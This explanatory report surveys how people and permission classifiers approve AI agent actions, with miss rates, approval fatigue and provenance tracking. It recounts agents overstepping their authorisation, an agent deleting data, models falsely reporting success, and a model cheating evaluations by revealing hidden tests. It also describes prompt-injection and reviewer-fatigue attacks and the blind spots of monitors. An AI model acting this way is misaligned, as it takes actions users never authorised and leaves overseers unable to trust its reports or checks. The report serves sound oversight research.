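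Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls that its customers' agents made through its programming interface. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, though that doesn't mean anyone approved the action. The 73% is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's researchers found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Another measure, the share of calls that appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, was 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls. Nearly half of all the calls came from software engineering, so this share could be much higher among agents that handle payments or correspondence.

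People require fewer approvals as they gain experience with an agent. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they have switched from approving each action to watching and intervening, and it argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

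Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the cost rule where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as is often the case in programming. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. A person can step in effectively only if there is time between the action and the harm. In the accounts agent's trace, the bank accepted the payment two seconds after the request.

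## Do people catch the harmful action when asked?

Nobody can step in within two seconds, so an approval prompt is the last chance for a person to stop the 4,800-euro payment. Whether the prompt is worthwhile depends partly on the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, which ranged from 14% to 76% in experiments from 2026. Reviewers did worst when a single dangerous request appeared among many others, and best when half the requests were harmful and the prompt explained the action's consequences.

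### One dangerous command in a coding session

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This post compares people with the company's permission classifier, a model that decides in a person's place whether a proposed action may run. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

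Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Combining the testers' decisions with the classifier's would have helped little, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. A harness that ran a command only if both allowed it would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

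Anthropic sells the product that contains this classifier, and it published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they probably had less reason to read carefully than a developer whose files are at risk. The post also gives no false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions a reviewer blocks) for either side of the experiment, and a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. It doesn't explain how the company chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so fatigue may not account for the whole drop from 17% to 5%. But these weaknesses would have to be very large to account for the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%.

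In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9% of commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more revealing. Plans are easier to understand than commands, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how much harm they catch.

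Many people remove the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used the mode that skips approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips approvals. 5% of users have a standing rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have one that allows any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Many of these users must also be among the 62%. For all of them, a prompt's miss rate, the share of harmful actions the reviewer lets through, hardly matters because they see few prompts.

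The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the classifier. However, a model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

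### Unrequested actions in an ordinary day

People did much better in Yan's simulated day, in which seven of the 18 actions were overreach. The three groups differed in how permission worked:

| Group | How permission worked | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action (34 people) | The participant decided on all 18 actions | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review (44 people) | A model allowed 8 actions and passed 10 to the participant | 53.9% | 46.1% |
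| Standing rules (35 people) | The participant's own rules allowed, blocked or asked | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

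Most of the standing rules said "ask", so most decisions came back to the participants as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because this group answered fewer prompts than the group that was asked about every action. The study can't show why they approved so much, but many participants didn't stick to their earlier views. Before the simulated day, they had judged examples of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group had said the agent should never take that kind of action but was later prompted about one because their rule said "ask". They approved it in 24 of those cases.

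Approving overreach is not always a mistake, however. One of the seven actions was an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the user's flight. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the call, perhaps because they found it helpful. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, this group blocked 68% of the overreach.

### Why the two experiments rank people and models differently

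In Anthropic's experiment the classifier did far better than people, whereas in Yan's the group with automated review blocked slightly less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. The main reason is that Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions. People therefore made the final decision on overreach in both groups, and the gap between 59.6% and 53.9% is small enough to be due to chance.

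If Yan's model had blocked everything it passed on for review, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also three of the 11 actions the task required, including booking the ride to the airport. So Yan's results don't show that people are better reviewers than models.

They do show that people can catch far more than 13.6%. The two experiments differed in at least four ways that could explain this:

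| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | One planted in each session | 7 of 18 |
| Prompts | Sometimes more than 50 | At most 18 |
| Reviewer's knowledge of the task | A project set up for the study | Familiar tasks such as e-mail and travel, with stated goals |
| Kind of harm | A dangerous command | An action outside the request, described in everyday words |

A participant who sees overreach in seven of 18 requests soon learns to expect more, while a tester who has approved 50 ordinary commands learns to expect another ordinary one. Reviewers also need to know the task, because they can only recognise overreach by comparing the action with what the user wanted. A plain-language request such as "Post publicly that the user is traveling" is also easier to judge than a line of code. Since the experiments differed in all these ways at once, nobody can tell from them how much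 each difference affects whether people catch the harmful action.

The accounts manager's situation resembles each experiment in part. She knows the suppliers and understands what a payment is, which should help. But nearly all the invoices she sees are genuine, so she has little reason to expect fraud. Neither 14% nor 60% is a safe estimate of her rate. The company could measure it by occasionally inserting a fake request to pay a changed account, with the harness set to block the payment whatever she answers.

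### When every step looks permitted

A careful reviewer will still miss harm that the permission prompt doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies individual invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

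The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. But sending the file breaks the user's instruction because of what the agent put in it several steps earlier. A reviewer who sees only the request to send the file cannot know this.

Hossain and colleagues built the Cumulative Consent Ledger to bring the earlier steps into the prompt. A recorder that the agent can't alter logs each tool call. The ledger then tracks lineage, meaning which earlier data each file came from, using this rule:

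L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here z′ is a new file, z₁ to zₖ are the items the agent read to make it, and L(z) is the list of item z's origins. The symbol ∪ combines the lists, and ⊇ means the new file's list includes everything on the combined list. So `report.csv` inherits the origin "raw invoice rows". If the agent copies it to `totals.csv`, the copy inherits the same origin, even though its name doesn't show it.

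The rule is deliberately cautious, since a file inherits an origin even if the agent copied nothing from it. A legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the ledger has to check how the agent made the file as well as what it made it from. Before the file goes out, the ledger compares the combined effect with the user's instruction and classes the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when records are missing, so that a gap doesn't count as permission.

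The reviewer sees the user's original words, the exact action and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The statement doesn't include a verdict, so the reviewer still has to judge whether this is a violation. Each claim links to the logged events that support it.

To test this design, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, 12 each. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

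| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

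Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. The ledger and the full log contained the same facts, so the drop from 32.5% with the log to 24.2% with the ledger would have to come from how the ledger organised them. After adjustment, the estimated difference is 7.9 points in the ledger's favour, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it. The study had only 20 people per prompt and the analysis wasn't planned in advance, so the results can't show whether the organisation helped.

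The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each. A single sentence may not be enough to explain how data passed through several files.

Reviewers took twice as long per decision with the ledger as with the short description, and they approved slightly fewer harmless actions. The extra 17 seconds cost about 14 cents at 30 euros an hour, which is little when the harm could be thousands of euros. Wrongly refused actions may cost more than the added time. The catch rate of 76% would probably fall in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of the requests are harmful.

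The company can stop some violations without relying on a reviewer's judgement. Hossain and colleagues also let the ledger block every action it classed as a violation or unknown. In tests with two small models, the number of runs with unsafe effects fell from 110 to 13 of the 240 containing an attack, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 214 to 206 of 240. The lineage rule contributed a good deal to this. Without it, the ledger detected 60% of the violations spread over several steps with one of the models, down from 86%. But when records were incomplete, blocking unknown actions reduced the completion of harmless tasks to 77%, so the company would need good logs first.

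Prompts that hide an action's effect have contributed to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched to automatic approval in 80, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code `setup.py` contains run.

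These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. They do suggest that showing more of a command, or showing it more exactly, won't always help, since the command's effect may depend on files the prompt doesn't show. Similarly, a prompt could show the accounts manager the exact account number but not that the number came from an e-mail.

### Active and confident reviewers also miss errors

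People can miss defects even when they check an agent's work instead of approving it unread. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing agents, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Sometimes they had evidence and misread it. A log of their activity would still have made their review look diligent. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

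A better display can make people's confidence less reliable. In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors when they read the usual list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display, which put green check marks beside requirements that appeared to be met, made people more confident, especially when they were wrong. The paper suggests that incorrect check marks may have misled them. Yan's participants also felt in control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the least overreach. The accounts company therefore can't tell whether its approvals work by asking the manager how confident she is.

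People find it particularly hard to notice when someone has compromised their agent. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's advice about whom to hire. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could recognise AI risks. These attacks were designed to deceive, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary mistakes. But the false e-mail about the supplier's bank details is this kind of attack, and the manager would learn about it from an agent she trusts.

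Expertise didn't reliably protect people. In some scenarios, IT specialists were more susceptible because they focused on the agent's process rather than its output. Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because a warning made the agent seem transparent. They recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to check. For the accounts manager, such a warning could hold the payment and show the supplier's old telephone number beside the new account number, so the manager could check with one call.

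People watching an agent work live can miss what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that operate websites by clicking on the screen. Oversight helped them avoid manipulative designs, but eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Some agents asked before placing an order but chose among several valid options without asking, so a person who approves such an order may never learn that the agent left an expensive extra selected.

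### How many prompts can one person handle?

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away.

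People don't treat every request alike, though. In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A prompt about a changed account would therefore plausibly get more attention than the twentieth routine invoice. But these are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom probably have strong views on the subject, and people may overstate their care. Salerno and colleagues also warn against reading repeated approvals as a preference. If a harness turns 50 quick approvals into a standing rule, it may make permanent a habit that came from fatigue.

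Studies found similar behaviour well before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment in which people accepted consent dialogs without weighing them up when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate, and a 2012 study in which few users paid attention to the permission screens of Android apps. Research on automation bias since the 1990s has also found that people tend to trust automated systems too much and check them too little.

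The evidence is mixed on whether people get better at catching harmful actions as they get used to agents. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, which looks like learning, but many practitioners say they read individual prompts less carefully than they used to. Some people expect users to improve, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) replies that the tasks differ, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a long plan while it is still running. This difference is a reason to doubt that users will improve, but it doesn't show whether they will.

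If attention is limited, asking about more actions can make oversight less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfect at first and becomes less reliable after a certain number of prompts:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of prompts so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th prompt, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

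Turan combined this reviewer with a model that scored 125 actions for risk. The harness asks about every action above a chosen score and lets the rest run. If it asks too rarely, dangerous actions run without review. If it asks too often, they reach a reviewer who has stopped paying attention. The safest setting was therefore somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
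|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This study is a simulation, and its main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The exact percentages mean little for real companies, since the actions were deliberately difficult and two-thirds of them were dangerous by Turan's own labels. Those labels are debatable, because when a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the three agreed only moderately on which actions were dangerous.

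The experiments with people support parts of the model. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but they started at 17%, not 100%. In Yan's study, people with 10 prompts did no better than people with 18, so the number of prompts may not matter much when it is small.

The same trade-off appears with Anthropic's rates. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, one of them harmful, and the harness asks a reviewer about only the 20 riskiest, which include the harmful one 90% of the time. If she catches 17% of the harmful actions she is asked about, she would stop this one in about 15% of cases. If the harness asks about all 100, she catches the harmful action at most 17% of the time when it falls in the first half and about 5% when it falls in the second, or at most about 11% overall. Asking about fewer actions is safer here only because the selection usually includes the harmful one. If it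 did so just half the time, she would stop the harmful action in about 9% of cases, and asking about everything would be better.

Companies draw similar conclusions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also describes Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, and work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

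Turan simulated such an attack by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the harness asked permission for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it asked permission for 26%, the attack began to work only with about 100 harmless actions. A criminal could try this on the accounts company by sending dozens of small changes to harmless supplier details before the false bank details. If the harness asks the manager only about changes of account, she won't see the small changes, so they can't tire her.

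## Can a model approve actions in a person's place?

If the harness requires the accounts manager's approval only for changed accounts, something else has to check the actions she never sees. Developers of coding agents increasingly use a permission classifier for this. Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. In other tests, it missed between 6% and 81% of harmful actions, and the range is this wide mostly because the tests were so different.

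### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes three levels of checking:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. The user's own narrow allow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside any that would allow almost every command.
2. The agent may edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can review those edits through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files.
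3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. An action that passes runs at once. If the filter flags an action, the model examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions need only the one-word answer, which saves computation.

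The classifier's instructions list more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletions, sending internal data outside and disabling logs. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it. Users can add trusted services, further rules and exceptions.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness prompts the user. If no user is connected, it ends the run.

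### What the classifier doesn't see

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's text because it may contain a persuasive but wrong justification, such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier". It also removes tool results because web pages, files and e-mails can contain planted instructions that could mislead the classifier as well as the agent. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent if they look like an attack.

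Anthropic tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It got worse at recognising overreach when the inputs included the agent's text and the tool results. It missed the least overreach when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

However, the classifier can't check where the agent got its information. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. For the 4,800-euro payment, a classifier of this kind would receive "Pay this week's invoices" and a request containing an account number. The criminal's e-mail couldn't influence it directly, but without the supplier file, it couldn't tell that the account had changed.

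Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps by giving the classifier facts that don't depend on what the agent reports. According to its August post, these include whether a code repository is public or private and which unsaved changes a command might discard. The accounts company could similarly have its harness compare each account number with the supplier file and pass the result to the classifier.

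A command's effect can also depend on files that the classifier doesn't see. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shall We Approve?* with pairs of tasks in which the same command started a harmful program in one task and a harmless program in the other. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A stricter check wouldn't have been enough, because a classifier that received the whole conversation but no evidence of the command's effects blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

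Wu and colleagues then ran each command in an isolated environment before the classifier judged it, and gave the classifier a report of what the command had changed. In Claude Code, this cut the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm to 6.9%, and the classifier blocked only 2.0% of the matching harmless tasks. Both the agent and the classifier used models from companies other than Anthropic, so the figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it. The method also doesn't suit payments to an outside bank, because a trial payment would move real money.

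### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on tool calls from its own staff's work, on cases of real overreach, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

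Out of 1,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block about 85, and the two stages together would block about 4. At these rates, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless calls with the first stage alone and about 5,000 with both. The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged, and some of those it releases are harmful.

When harmful actions are rare, most blocks are mistaken even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 harmless calls and one harmful one. The classifier will block about 4 of the harmless calls and has an 83% chance of catching the harmful one, so about five in six of its blocks will be wrong. After a wrong block, the agent usually needs one more attempt.

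The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%, because it rests on only 52 cases. It corresponds to 9 misses. A standard formula for the 95% interval of a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, the interval for the true miss rate in such cases runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may be an average over several runs.

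The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

A company whose agent takes few but costly actions might prefer the first stage alone. If these rates held for payments and the accounts agent made 40 a week, the cautious filter would wrongly flag three or four of them, and the manager could check those in a few minutes. But the rates come from programming work, so the company would have to measure its own.

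### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, a user tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then overwrites the code's shared history, and the classifier accepts the request as permission. In another, the classifier treats the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

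People and models can disagree about consent even when the model has detailed records of what an agent did. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of agents' respect for authority, used a model with such records to judge each run. The paper reports 97% agreement between the model and a human judge in a validation sample, but also that such a model may treat context as permission where a person reads the request more narrowly.

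The highest published miss rate comes from Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to clean up or restart parts of a simulated computer system, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each system also contained similar items that the agent was not entitled to touch, for example because they belonged to someone else. In these tests, Claude Code attempted 253 changes:

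| | Harmful changes missed | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The other 93 changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. Of these edits, 51 were harmful. In AmPermBench, these files represent running services and stored data, so reviewing the edits later is less of a safeguard than it is for ordinary code.

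The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because Anthropic's cases are accidents from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also tested only one agent model, with auto mode as it was in April 2026. A model judged whether each change was harmful, and it agreed with a person on 44 of 50 changes.

The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady trend in between, so vague wording was apparently not the main problem. More likely, the classifier couldn't check which items belonged to the user because that information was in the tool results it never received. With auto mode, the agent completed 32.8% of these tasks safely, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no permission checks.

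### Later versions and other products

Auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later version made it the starting mode on every plan. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week.

Before the August change, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary overreach,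 so the 7% can't replace the 17%, which the August post doesn't update.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test attacks that use planted instructions, which a criminal might put in an e-mail. None of the attacks worked against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% worked against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so it had almost nothing left to prevent.

OpenAI introduced a similar mode, Auto-review, in its coding agent Codex in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the mode changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or the approval policy. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720, and the agent stopped to ask a person about only three.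 In tests with synthetic overreach, the reviewer missed 9.7% of cases. This is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but invented cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

Cursor, another coding product, lets its classifier open files before deciding, which should help when a command's effect depends on a file. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts about 7% of conversations at least once, but they don't publish a miss rate. Infrequent interruptions are convenient for users, but they don't show that the classifier catches harmful actions, because one that approved everything would interrupt users even less.

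### Does this count as human authorisation?

Defenders of automated approval can argue that a person still decides, but does so earlier and for a whole class of actions, just as a head of finance sets payment rules without looking at every payment. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the realistic alternative to automated approval may be a tired reviewer or no approval prompts at all.

This argument is strongest when somebody at the company wrote the policy. Anthropic's classifier comes with a complete set of rules, so users can start without writing any. Since August, many haven't had to choose the mode either. In those cases, the policy is largely the vendor's. People who do write rules still depend on a model to apply them. When Yan simulated rules that forbade one type of action, the model that sorted tools by their consequences failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have covered.

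The agent and the classifier may also make the same mistakes, particularly if they come from the same developer. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measures overreach on harmless tasks. A survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), describes a similar benchmark, in which Claude Code overreached in 0.0% of runs when the request stated what the agent was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when that statement was missing. Claude Code's classifier needs the same information to recognise overreach.

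Suppose an agent overreaches once in each of 17 tasks out of 100. A classifier that misses 17% of those actions would let about 3 through, while one that misses 81% would let about 14 through. The company therefore needs to know the miss rate on the requests that lead its agent to overreach, because an average over all requests could be misleading. Using another company's model as the classifier might reduce the errors that the agent and classifier share, but the company would still need to know that miss rate.

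Vendors also have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models. Customers notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so a vendor has a commercial reason to make its classifier lenient. *Overeager Coding Agents* points out that vendors' tests cover a single agent on a closed set of cases. Outsiders can partly correct for this. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode without Anthropic's involvement, and OpenAI publishes the code of Auto-review.

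A harder problem is that nobody is answerable for the individual decision. If a classifier had approved the 4,800-euro payment, the company could record the classifier's version and who chose it. But that person would not have seen the payment, and the supplier couldn't hold the classifier responsible for it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) adds that a company has to decide when a reviewing model may overrule the agent, because a reviewer can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. In tests with two models, giving the reviewer an explicit list of possible actions eliminated these errors for only one model, which then also declined useful corrections.

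Whether a classifier is enough depends on how the requirement is worded. A classifier can help a company show that an agent stays within limits set by a named person, provided the company measures how often the classifier fails. The six cyber-security agencies recommend that a person approve each high-impact action, and a classifier can't meet that requirement, however accurate it becomes. An exhausted manager who clicks "allow" would formally meet it, even if she caught fewer frauds than the classifier.

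The company can have the manager approve some actions and the model approve others. Claude Code applies permission rules before it consults the classifier, so a similar design could require the manager's approval for every payment to a changed account and leave routine actions to the model. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

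## How can an agent's claims about its work be tested?

The company usually learns how the 4,800-euro payment went by reading the agent's own report, whether a manager or a model approved it. Suppose the report reads, "I paid INV-2207. The payment is correct. I used the new account because the supplier has changed banks." Each sentence is a different kind of claim, and a test that settles one may not settle the others.

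### Three claims about one payment

| Claim | What to compare it with | Test | Result (third row assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I paid INV-2207" | The state of an outside system | Look for the payment on the bank statement | The payment is there |
| "The payment is correct" | A standard for what counts as correct | Compare the amount with the order, and call the supplier's old number about the account | The amount is right but the account is wrong |
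| "I used the new account because the supplier has changed banks" | What the agent does in other circumstances | Run the task again without the e-mail | The agent uses the old account |

As with "paid and reconciled", ordinary code can verify the first claim, but somebody has to decide what the second one covers. In software the standard for "correct" is often a set of automated tests, and in mathematics it is a proof. Where neither exists, an expert has to judge whether the work is correct.

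To check the third claim, the company needs a test environment in which payments move no money. It gives the agent the same invoice several times with the e-mail and several times without it, since a model can act differently from one run to the next. If the agent uses the new account only when the e-mail is there, the e-mail caused the change. The company can then send the same bank details from an unknown address. If the agent still pays the new account, it accepted a stranger's message and was less careful than its stated reason suggests.

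### False reports of success

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model made false reports about its work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to excerpts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, based on reporting by The New York Times, describes about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems acted without instructions. The break-ins got most of the attention, but the systems also hid mistakes and made up data. An agent's report can also be too pessimistic. The coding service Replit's agent deleted data and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore it.

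These cases show that agents misreport their work, but not how often. In one measurement, about 7% of METR's Hugging Face transcripts contained falsified tool calls, but most of those agents ran on a research model, so the rate for an accounts agent could be very different.

False reports do the most damage on tasks where the agent often fails. Let *s* be the share of tasks the agent really completes, and *f* the share of its failures that it reports as successes. If it also reports every real success, then

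chance that a reported success is real = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)·*f*)

If an agent reports half of its failures as successes and completes 95% of its tasks, about 97% of its reported successes are real. If it completes only 50%, the figure falls to 67%, even though it reports its failures just as honestly.

The company can estimate how often reported successes are false by checking a random sample of them. If it checks 60 and finds none false, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all reported successes are false. Such checks matter more when other agents use the reports. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that one agent's assumptions or errors can become another agent's input without anyone inspecting them. For example, a second agent that prepares the monthly accounts would treat "paid and reconciled" as a fact.

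### When cheating decides the score

Agents can also pass a test without doing the work it is supposed to measure. In June 2026, this kept METR (2026) from reliably estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

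METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness, though it gives no percentage. The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

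| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the cheating attempts are excluded. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule and well within it under the second.

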